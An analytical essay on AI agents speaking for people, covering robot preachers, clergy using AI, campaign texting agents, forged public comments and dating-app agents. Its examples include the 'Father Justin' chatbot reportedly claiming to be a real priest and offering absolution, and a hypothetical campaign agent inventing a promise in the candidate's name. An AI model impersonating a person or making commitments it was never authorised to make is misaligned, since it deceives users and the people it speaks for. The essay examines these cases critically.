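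So the proxy speaks for the absent partner, who must still consent until the vows are made. Ruth's standing instruction to console colleagues is much less specific, because she named neither the person nor the loss. A machine could probably read out a precise mandate as faithfully as a cousin could. But the code's rules were written for human proxies, and a couple who relied on an app would have good reason to doubt that they were married.

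Catholics have to confess their own sins to a priest and can't send a proxy, although they may use an interpreter, who must keep the confession secret. A Catholic could ask a chatbot how to prepare, but she couldn't have an agent compile her sins from her emails and confess them for her. In 2002 a Vatican council on communications stated that there are no sacraments on the internet.

The church holds that a priest can be distracted, sinful or even an unbeliever and still give a valid sacrament, as long as he intends to do what the church does. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a lifeless tool needs no intention because its user moves it, but a minister is a living instrument who also moves himself, so he has to direct his own act towards the sacrament.

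*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, mentions SanTO, a robot introduced to South American Catholics in 2019 with the promise of hearing confessions. SanTO can record what a penitent says and answer with a Bible verse, but it can't absolve anyone because it isn't a priest. Absolution from an unbelieving priest is at worst hollow, in Austin's terms, but a robot's attempt is a misfire, meaning that no absolution takes place. A priest might argue that he could use the robot as a tool and supply the intention himself. He would then have to attend to each penitent, so the agent's ability to act alone would save him no time.

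### Prayers that run by themselves

Some prayers don't seem to need anyone's attention. Tibetan Buddhists regard turning a prayer wheel, a cylinder filled with rolls of printed mantras, as equivalent to reciting the mantras. They also build wheels that a stream, the wind or an electric motor can turn when nobody is there. Some Chinese Buddhists keep a small electronic box at home that chants the Buddha's name all day.

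Buddhist prayer wheels are the best counterexample to the idea that a prayer must come from a mind at that moment. A Buddhist who believes that the mantra itself does good has no obvious reason to object if a computer repeats it. Teachers do encourage people to turn the wheel with compassion in mind, so the person's intention still matters. But someone who puts a wheel in a stream acts once, and the water keeps it turning, which is much like giving an agent a standing instruction.

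Unlike a prayer wheel, an agent can send messages to people. Suppose Ruth's agent ends the note to Daniel with "I am praying for you". That would be false unless Ruth prayed too, even if the agent generated a prayer for him every morning. If she were a Buddhist and had set up a prayer wheel for his mother, she could tell him that instead. The agent would be more useful if it reminded her each morning to pray. It could also suggest a prayer, since people of many faiths pray from books and mean the words they read.

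People can pray mechanically too. In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV told priests that a life of prayer was not "the routine of reciting the breviary as quickly as possible", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV Tells Priests Not to Use AI to Write Homilies* (2026). The breviary is the book of prayers that priests say every day. A priest who rushes through it is somewhat like a motor-driven prayer wheel, but he can notice that he is rushing and start again.

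### The Pope's advice on homilies

At a closed meeting on 19 February, Pope Leo XIV asked the clergy of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies, the sermons that priests give at Mass, with AI (Leo XIV, 2026, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*). He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without exercise. More importantly, he said, to give a true homily is to share faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". He told the priests that people want to see their priests' faith and experience of knowing and loving Christ.

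Leo gave this as advice, not as a rule, and his two reasons lead to different limits. The argument about the brain is a reason against letting AI do the research as well as the writing, and equally against copying a homily from a book. The argument about faith is narrower. A priest who believes every line of an AI draft could share his faith by preaching it, just as a mourner can mean a borrowed poem. But the draft can't contain his experience unless he adds it, and Leo thinks the parish has come to hear that experience.

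Fully Catholic's *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says* (2026) reports that other Catholic clergy who spoke to the news agency ACI Prensa accept AI as an aid. Alfonso Peña, a priest at Seville's cathedral, thinks it can provide ideas and inspiration, but that a homily also depends on knowing the community. Alberto Figueroa, a bishop in Puerto Rico, learned only minutes before a Mass that he had to preach about St Joseph. When another priest offered to have AI write the homily, Figueroa refused. He instead used AI to review a letter by Pope Francis about the saint, and then preached in his own words.

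Figueroa's case is a good argument against avoiding AI altogether. He needed to refresh his memory of one document, and what he said about it was still his own. Ignacio Amorós, another priest, also finds AI useful for locating biblical texts, but he warns against handing it the entire search. He believes the time a priest spends reading and reflecting gives God room to speak to him. This is a religious version of Weirich's point that thinking about how to express care is part of caring. A nonbeliever can still see a practical benefit, because a priest who spends an hour looking for the right passage is likely to think about the people who will hear it.

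An agent with access to the parish inbox could pick up some local knowledge, for example that a factory has closed or that several families are in mourning. But it could also put something into the homily that a parishioner had told the priest in confidence. A priest who skimmed the draft on Sunday morning might not remember where the detail came from.

The polling firm Barna found that 94 percent of Protestant pastors were concerned about AI misinterpreting Scripture and 63 percent about AI replacing them, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Among practising Christians, 72 percent were worried about replacement.

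### Experiments with robot preachers

Mindar, a robot in the form of the Buddhist deity of mercy, began preaching at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto in 2019. Jackson and colleagues used it to test a theory about how religions spread. According to this theory, which resembles the signalling theory of apologies, people learn most readily from those who act in ways that would be against their interests if they didn't believe what they said. Someone who claims that a blue mushroom is safe becomes more convincing by eating it. A priest who stays celibate gives similar evidence of his faith, but a robot can't do this because it has nothing to give up.

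In the first study, the researchers questioned 398 visitors leaving either Mindar's hall or a nearby building where a human was preaching. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and let them donate any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80 percent gave something, compared with 68 percent of those who had heard Mindar.

More of the human preacher's listeners believed in God (62 percent, compared with 39 percent of Mindar's). The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations. But the sermons also differed, and Mindar's included special effects, so the visitors may have been reacting to more than the preacher.

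The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with both problems. A robot and a human gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days, in random order. The 239 visitors were each paid 5 Singapore dollars, from which they could donate. Those who heard the robot gave roughly a quarter less, and fewer of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple. They also found the temple less credible, so a congregation may blame the institution that chose the machine. Everyone who came on the same day heard the same preacher, and the study lasted two weeks, so a few unusual days could have skewed the result even with 239 visitors.

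In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Jackson had written it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a preacher and others that it came from an AI program. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how committed they would feel to their church and their faith if they heard it at their own place of worship. The average was 6.41 among those told it came from a preacher and 5.41 among those told it came from AI. The gap in credibility ratings was much larger, with 7.55 for the preacher and 4.40 for the AI program.

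That larger drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three credibility questions was whether the author believed the sermon's message. Most people would say that a computer program didn't, whatever they thought of the sermon. The temple donations are better evidence because visitors gave up real money, though only small amounts.

Jackson and colleagues also found that in Kyoto, hearing the robot Mindar made visitors who found human preachers very credible much less likely to donate, but made almost no difference to other visitors. Jackson told Cosmos that many people seem to think robots could be effective preachers, but that more are unconvinced.

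None of these studies included a priest who reads out an AI-written homily as his own, which is what Leo warned against. The third comes closest, because it changed only the supposed author. But a parish priest also visits the sick and buries the dead, so his congregation has much more evidence of his faith than Jackson's readers had about an anonymous author. His homily might lose less if people knew about the AI. If he had hidden it, they could also feel deceived, whereas Mindar's listeners had no reason to feel that way.

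### Answering in a pastor's name

A chatbot trained on Rabbi Josh Fixler's old sermons wrote a new one and delivered it in an AI version of his voice to members of his Houston synagogue, Emanu El, The New York Times reported in January 2025. The sermon was about what it means to be a neighbour in the age of AI. The congregation was mistaken for only a few minutes, because Fixler then stood up and told them that the words weren't his.

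In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched "Father Justin", an AI character in priestly clothes. The organisation presented it as an AI, but users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution. Within days, Catholic Answers removed the title and the clerical dress. Telling users at the start that they are talking to an AI may therefore not be enough if the program later says otherwise.

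Justin was an invented priest, but an agent that answers messages for a real pastor could mislead people more seriously, because they already know and trust the person it imitates. Suppose a man writes to his pastor late at night that he has started drinking again, and the agent sends a warm, sensible reply within a minute. He may feel better and sleep. But he now believes that his pastor knows, when the pastor hasn't read the message and won't know to ask how he is. On Sunday the man may take an ordinary handshake as a sign of disapproval or tact.

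The quality of the advice is a separate problem. In Raskin's *AI Paskening Halacha*, a rabbi explains that a ruling requires knowing the legal sources, the details of the question, and the asker's situation and level of observance. He thinks AI can help collect information but is limited in judging the person. An agent with years of a rabbi's correspondence might judge better than he expects, but it would miss whatever that rabbi learned in conversation and never wrote down.

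Institutions have tried giving automated advice under their own name instead. In 2019, Dubai's government launched a chatbot that answered simple questions about prayer, such as whether a worshipper may fight off someone trying to disrupt it, according to CSIS's *Cyber-Sheikh*. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that the government ended the service within two years as it turned to more commercial uses of AI. The closure therefore doesn't show that worshippers rejected it. Egypt's fatwa authority has been more restrictive, ruling in January 2026 that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

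Most Americans don't want AI to give religious advice. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 73 percent thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66 percent thought it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Yet 46 percent accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support, so people don't seem to object merely because a subject is personal.

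A November 2025 Barna Group survey of 1,514 adults seems to point the other way. According to Gloo, which sells technology to churches and was Barna's partner in the research, one in three adults and 44 percent of millennials said that AI's spiritual guidance was as trustworthy as a pastor's. The two results are compatible, because some people may think that AI gives sound advice and still want it kept out of religion, while others may call AI as trustworthy as a pastor because they trust neither. Both surveys were about AI as an adviser, not about an agent that replies as a pastor the respondent knows.

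At the meeting in Rome, Leo also urged priests to take Communion and the anointing of the sick to ill parishioners. He praised the lay people who often bring Communion instead, but said this didn't mean a priest could "stay at home watching things on the internet". An agent that handles hall bookings and service times could give a priest more time for those visits. But if the agent also answers a parishioner who writes that she is afraid of dying, the priest may never learn that he should have visited her.

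## Should an agent speak to voters or officials for someone?

Unlike a priest, who could answer all his parishioners' messages given enough time, a candidate for the US Congress can't personally answer hundreds of thousands of constituents, and they don't expect it. They are used to speeches drafted by speechwriters and calls from volunteers. Citizens who write to officials also get help, often from campaign groups that supply the letter. Agents can take over both kinds of message, but voters need to know whether the candidate will stand by what the agent tells them, while officials need to know whether the people named on the letters hold the views in them.

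### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of American campaigns used agents to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The agent can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and, in some campaigns, tries to change their minds.

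In almost every case, a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist interviewed for NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes a company, Convos, whose agent sends the first text as well. Either way, the agent handles everything after the first text, because no campaign could check thousands of answers a day before they go out.

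Some companies train the agent to sound like the candidate, while others have it speak about the candidate as an assistant would. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the liberal judge Chris Taylor. The agent introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 1 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

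Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It estimates that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If each text had gone to a different person, at least 125,000 people would have replied, far more than the number of conversations it reported. The company may count only the longer exchanges as conversations, or it may have texted many people several times.

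Vendors argue that voters rarely get quick, direct answers and that the agent provides them. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, calls it "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" because it answers within 30 seconds, in any language, and goes straight to the question. He told Deseret News that voters can text the number again at any time in the campaign for an immediate reply. A nurse coming off a night shift could ask where a candidate stands on hospital staffing, and so could someone who speaks only Vietnamese. The agent will give the campaign's side, as a leaflet does, but voters can ask it questions.

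Two people who sell older kinds of political texting object. Josh Justice of Peerly, whose platform lets volunteers text voters, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though he accepts it for analysing data or guiding volunteers. He told Javaid that a disclaimer would make AI texting a lot better but would defeat the original purpose, which was contact between people. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries more about what the agent might say. It could give false information, or a hostile voter could lead it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men would lose business if campaigns switched to agents, while Carroll would gain it. Rifkin's objection is easier to meet, because a better model would make fewer mistakes, whereas Justice's would apply even to a model that made none.

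The vendors also say that agents help campaigns listen. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to". Suppose a voter spends 20 minutes telling the agent how her family lost its health insurance. Parsi might later learn that insurance was the third most common worry in her county. That would be useful, and possibly more than he would have learned without the agent, but he still wouldn't have heard her story. She is less likely to be misled than the man who wrote to his pastor about his drinking, because few voters imagine that a candidate personally texts thousands of strangers. But she is more likely to think Parsi is texting her himself if the agent writes "I'm so sorry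 you went through that" in his voice.

### Speechwriters, spokespeople and volunteers

Politicians have long used other people's words, but a candidate reads her speechwriter's draft and cuts any line she doesn't believe. She delivers the rest in public, where everyone hears the same words and reporters can quote them back to her years later. With AI texting, she or her staff approve the source material, but she never sees the sentences the agent composes from it.

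A press spokesperson is a closer comparison, because spokespeople also answer unexpected questions without clearing each sentence. But they are named people who know they could lose their jobs over a careless answer. They also speak mostly to journalists, who compare their statements with earlier ones. An agent's conversations are private, so voters can compare the answers they get only if they happen to talk to each other.

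Unlike an agent, a volunteer also speaks as a supporter. When she says "I'm voting for her because she helped my brother", the volunteer, not the candidate, is the principal in Goffman's sense. An agent has no vote and no brother, so it can only invent such a reason or leave it out. The volunteer has also given up her Saturday, which shows the voter that at least one person thinks the candidate is worth the effort. An agent's call doesn't show this, because a candidate who inspires nobody can still rent an agent.

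This contrast is strongest in door-to-door canvassing. More is lost when an agent replaces a neighbour who knocks on the door than when it replaces someone who sends campaign texts. Volunteers often text scripted messages to long lists of strangers, and some canvassers are paid. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that you can't tell who they come from anyway.

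Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how people judge a campaign's use of an AI chatbot instead of a human to talk to them. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and its aim would be either to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the approach on seven-point scales.

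| Effect on ratings (points out of 7) | Chatbot instead of human, US / UK | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the outreach is | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| How far it threatens their freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| How badly they think of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People found a chatbot about as objectionable as an open attempt to change their minds, but for a different reason. The open attempt made them feel pressured, while the chatbot did so only slightly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people see a machine as the wrong kind of speaker for politics, partly because a human campaigner can be held socially accountable for what he says. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, participants were especially likely to say that using a chatbot is not how campaigns should operate.

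Yet participants were no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to the human. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because nobody would argue with them or feel let down. Andrew Missey, the other founder of Convos, has similarly remarked that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI. His evidence is anecdotal, and participants in the experiment only imagined the contact. Still, a voter who thinks that campaigns shouldn't use agents may ask one a question anyway.

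### Who has to keep the agent's promises?

Suppose Ruth gets a text from the campaign of Helen Park, who is running for the state legislature. Ruth asks whether Park will keep the local maternity ward open. The campaign's material says only that Park supports rural hospitals, but the campaign's AI agent replies, "Yes, I'll make sure that ward stays open." Ruth votes for Park, and a year later Park votes for a budget that closes the ward.

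By Austin's standard Park hasn't promised anything, because she never heard the question and nobody else can promise for her. But she let the agent use her name so that voters would rely on what it told them. She can't keep that benefit and disown what the agent said when it becomes inconvenient. She should either treat the promise as hers or, as soon as her staff notice it, send a correction to Ruth and anyone else who received it, before they vote.

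A court is unlikely to help Ruth, since voters generally can't sue over broken campaign promises. Politicians normally keep their word to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it, but that depends on other people knowing what they said. The agent may have made the promise to Ruth alone. It may also have told a voter who wanted lower taxes that Park would close underused wards. Candidates have always been tempted to tell each audience what it wants to hear, but they could speak to only so many audiences, and they risked a reporter hearing two conflicting promises.

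Ruth is better off in one respect than if a volunteer had made the same promise at her door, because she has it in writing. The campaign also has every transcript and can search them for commitments. It would be reasonable to expect a campaign that uses an agent to do this regularly and to publish the agent's source material. The agent could quote Park's published position on hospitals, say that she hasn't taken one on this ward, and pass the question to staff. Convos told Wisconsin Public Radio that its agent relies only on material from the client. That helps, but a model given only Park's own leaflets could still have invented the promise about the ward.

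When an outside group runs the agent, the candidate has a good reason to refuse responsibility for it. Taylor's campaign said that it couldn't control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently. Defend Our Courts was answerable for what its agent told people about her, but it would not be the one serving on the court. Judges aren't supposed to promise how they will rule, so if the agent had made such a promise for Taylor, neither she nor the group could properly have kept it. An outside group's agent should therefore say who runs it and never write as the candidate.

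### Did the texts change any votes?

A month after the midterms, no study appears to have measured whether AI texting affected turnout or how people voted. Taylor's easy win in Wisconsin isn't evidence that the texts worked. Even if the agent had persuaded one in ten people who replied, which would be remarkable, it would have changed about 1,000 votes.

Campaigns could measure the effect on turnout fairly cheaply by leaving a random tenth of their list untexted and then checking the public records of who voted. They would need a survey to measure the effect on vote choice, which is secret. Companies have little reason to publish a disappointing result, and their clients may not want the attention. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that it is unclear how the public will see the tool.

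AI can persuade people who have agreed to talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further towards the policy than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7. In another experiment in the paper, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

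The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information that AI could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to type 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI, reread their own earlier conversations and see what it would have said in their place. Campaign agents also write short messages. Convos has its agent open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, since few people will read 294 words from a stranger on their phone. So a campaign agent may have a much smaller advantage over a good volunteer than the experiments suggest, although it can talk to thousands of people at once.

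A more basic difference is that the participants had signed up for a conversation, whereas about 99 percent of the voters Defend Our Courts texted never replied. Jessica Alter, whose non-profit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks overuse has ruined campaign texting. She told Javaid that it is a poor use of AI "to, like, rescue channels that people already hate".

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

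In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased down gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to sell a growing share of electric models and pay a fee on each gas one. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times, whose investigation appeared in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, that the district usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item.

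The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

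Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff grew suspicious after one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had written, and several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they had sent a comment. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

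Three people who knew nothing of their letters are enough to show that something went wrong, but not how often it happened. The five weren't a random sample, since someone who finds her name on a stranger's letter may be more likely to answer than someone who remembers sending it. Even with a random sample of five, the share of all senders in that position could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its database, so 20,000 genuine responses would have required only about 4 percent of them to take part.

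It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. The Los Angeles Times couldn't establish how the campaign used it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial. The answer makes little difference to the three people who knew nothing about their letters, because a letter sent in someone's name without their knowledge is a forgery whether a person or an AI wrote it.

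People also disagree about whether the emails decided the vote. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink, who had an obvious interest in advertising his success, boasted in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But the board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The vote was 7 to 5, so it would have been tied if one member had switched sides. Even a modest influence could therefore have mattered, but nobody has shown that it did.

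Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Takemura reported that neither had opened a formal investigation as of around March 2026, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. Twenty-two state and local officials have also called for an inquiry, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The officials' letter covers a second case, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose names had appeared without their consent on emails about air-quality rules. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said his letter "was forged".

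### Letters to 7,200 legislators

The South Coast staff noticed the emails partly because some were so clumsy. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether officials would notice better-written ones. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

Kreps and Kriner emailed state legislators letters written by students and letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and compared how many of each got a reply. The students wrote from both the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and Kreps and Kriner had GPT-3 use their letters as examples to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. To avoid looking like spam, they first phoned about 30 legislative offices to ask how much email they received,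 and then sent one message every other day, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

Overall, legislators replied to the machine-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often. On gun control and health care, there was almost no difference. On education, the machine-written letters got slightly more replies, but the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for machine-written letters was about 4 points lower.

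A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter. Many offices answer every plausible email with a standard paragraph, and replying did not require a legislator to change a vote. But the experiment shows that the letters passed the first check, at a time when few offices had any reason to suspect a machine. Some of GPT-3's letters contained errors that showed a machine had written them, such as one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Current models rarely make such mistakes, but offices are now more suspicious, so it is hard to guess how a repeat would turn out. No later field test on this scale appears to exist.

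The experiment had legislators answer messages from invented constituents, but anyone with a list of real voters could send such messages under real names. A legislator who looked up the sender would then find that person on the electoral roll.

### A view of one's own, in someone else's words

Suppose the council plans to cut the bus that takes Ruth's mother to the hospital. Ruth tells her agent that her mother would have to change buses twice and walk a long way, asks for a letter of objection, corrects it and sends it. The letter gives the council true information and the opinion of a resident who minds. These matter much more than Ruth's effort at composing it because the council, unlike Daniel, doesn't want to know whether she is fond of it. The council has no more reason to care who chose the words than if Ruth's sister had helped.

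The chatbot Resistbot has helped some ten million people in the United States write to their representatives, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. The same article cites an estimate that AI helped write about one in five complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. Such help gives someone who has lost money to a bank and writes poor English a better chance of being understood, and the complaint is still her own.

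The letter becomes doubtful when nobody has formed the opinion in it. Suppose Ruth has told her agent to "speak up for me on local issues". It reads about the bus in the council's newsletter, infers from her emails that she would object, and writes to the council. The guess may be right, but Ruth might have changed her mind if she had read that the money would pay for a late service that her mother needs more. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British AI service, reported in 2025, that can automatically send a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. The service accurately states the view of someone who opposes all building, but a planning officer will take each objection as a comment on that particular project, which the person may never have heard of.

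Campaign groups have long offered supporters a ready-made letter and a button to send it. Supporters who send it usually agree with it, but officials recognise the wording and discount it. AI lets the organiser give every supporter a different letter. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe the same technique on social media in *Puppets or partners?* and call it "cyborg propaganda". An app tells thousands of supporters what to post about a tax bill, for example, and AI writes each of them a post in their own style. The accounts are real and each person chooses to post, but to onlookers they seem to have reached the same opinion separately. One such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

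Kunst and colleagues consider two views of this. It could be a kind of union, through which people without lobbyists or large followings pool what influence they have, or it could turn citizens into mouthpieces for an organiser the audience can't see. The same campaign can be both, so a better test of its honesty is whether the organiser hides the coordination. Supporters who carry identical signs at a rally are also coordinated, but openly. If the bus campaign's letters are marked as coming through the campaign, Ruth and her neighbours lose nothing they were entitled to, because the council can still count them as objectors.

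Without that, the campaign is astroturfing, which means making an organised effort look like the spontaneous opinion of many citizens. Astroturfing doesn't require forged names. Even if all 20,000 South Coast emails came from people who agreed with them, a board that believed 20,000 people had each decided independently to write would have been misled.

### What officials learn from a pile of letters

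Officials use the number of letters they receive to judge how many people care about a proposal, and how much. They rarely read thousands of letters for their arguments. A poll might show that 60 percent of residents dislike a new fee, but most of them may soon forget about it. People who take the time to write probably care more. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that the system relies on "some friction, some effort" to show what matters to people. He doesn't know how he would tell what matters to them if AI removes that effort.

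Officials who count letters have the same problem that Daniel had with his condolence letters. Suppose a council normally gets 5 letters about a minor change and 50 about one that really hurts people, so 50 letters are a clear warning. If an organiser can produce 5,000 letters about either, the council gets 5,005 about the minor change and 5,050 about the harmful one, and it can't see the difference. The 45 extra people who were badly affected and wrote their own letters have lost their influence through no fault of their own.

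Duplicate text used to help officials detect manipulated comments, but a language model can make each letter different for almost nothing. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received 21.7 million. An organised campaign produced more than 8 million on one side, and a single student used a script to submit about 7 million on the other. The manipulation was easy to detect because 6 percent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total.

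Officials can give less weight to the volume of messages, as Kreps and Kriner recommend, and rely more on polls and town meetings. They can also write back. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the named senders knew nothing about them. Writing back exposes forged letters as long as the reply reaches the real person. It wouldn't work against Ruth's agent, which could answer the council from her account, with details about her mother, before she knew the council had written.

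Facts that officials can check are harder to fake than opinions. If Ruth's letter says that the 8.15 bus is the only one that reaches the hospital before the clinic opens, the council can check the timetable, and the point is equally valid whether one person or a thousand people make it. An organiser would gain less by sending 20,000 comments if the agency sorted them by argument instead of counting them, but the agency would still need another way to find out how many people were affected.

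In February 2026, Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let California's public agencies ignore AI-generated comments and make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public". The clarification should be uncontroversial, but letting agencies ignore comments could do harm if an agency applied the rule to everyone who had help with the wording. It would then reject a complaint from a resident with dyslexia along with fake grassroots comments. An agency needs to establish whether a real person stands behind a comment, and it can learn very little about that from a polished style.

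The South Coast district is considering a system that would verify that a human submitted each comment. Other suggestions in Planning Magazine are milder, such as asking for a postcode, or asking people who comment on a bike lane whether they cycle. An agent could answer both questions, so they would stop only careless campaigns. Stricter checks would stop more, but they would also deter residents who don't want to give their identity documents to the government office they are complaining about. Online comments opened the process to carers, shift workers and disabled people who couldn't get to a weekday hearing, and these residents will be the first to lose their say if officials stop trusting email and go back to counting who attends.

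## Do recipients have to agree to be addressed by an agent?

A council has to accept a resident's letter, whoever helped to write it, but private recipients have no such duty. They can leave a condolence note unanswered or ignore a match on a dating app. The user agrees to involve an agent by switching it on, but nobody asks the recipient. Recipients can refuse to deal with an agent only if they know that one is writing, and by then it has already reached them.

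### Willing to send, less willing to receive

If asked, many recipients would refuse to be addressed by an agent, including some who would like an agent of their own. Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love. In late 2025 the platform showed them mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them and asked seven questions about it.

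The researchers asked people how they would feel if their own agent talked to a potential partner while they were away. People could answer that they wanted to try it, that they might, or that they didn't want an agent responding for them. The researchers also asked how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them. People could answer that they would talk to it, that they might, that it was weird because they only wanted a real person, or that they would react badly. The researchers merged the last two of these answers, so each question had three levels of willingness. On these levels, 40.7 percent of people were more willing to use their own agent than to engage with someone else's, and 2.1 percent were more willing to engage with someone else's. About 36 percent rejected both, and 11 percent fully welcomed both.

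Comparing the answers directly could be misleading, because "might try it" and "might engage" may not express the same degree of willingness. The researchers therefore used a graded response model, a statistical method that test designers also use to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here, "ability" is how receptive a person is to agents, and "difficulty" is how receptive they have to be before they are likely to give a favourable answer. The average user scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation.

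For each answer, the model estimates a threshold, the score at which a person has an even chance of answering at least that favourably. The threshold for "I might try it" was −0.38, so even somewhat unreceptive people tended to consider using an agent. The thresholds for someone else's agent were +0.32 for "might engage" and +1.39 for definitely engaging. The probability that a person with score θ reaches a threshold b is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the question separates receptive people from unreceptive ones. The published values of a are 4.20 for using an agent and 2.82 for engaging with one. With these values, an average user (θ = 0) has an 83 percent chance of at least considering an agent of their own, but only a 29 percent chance of at least considering a conversation with someone else's.

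The model has one scale for sending and another for receiving because two scales fitted the answers better than one. The scales are closely correlated (0.92). When the researchers put all seven questions on a single scale, the gap between the two thresholds fell only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68.

### Four pairs in a hundred

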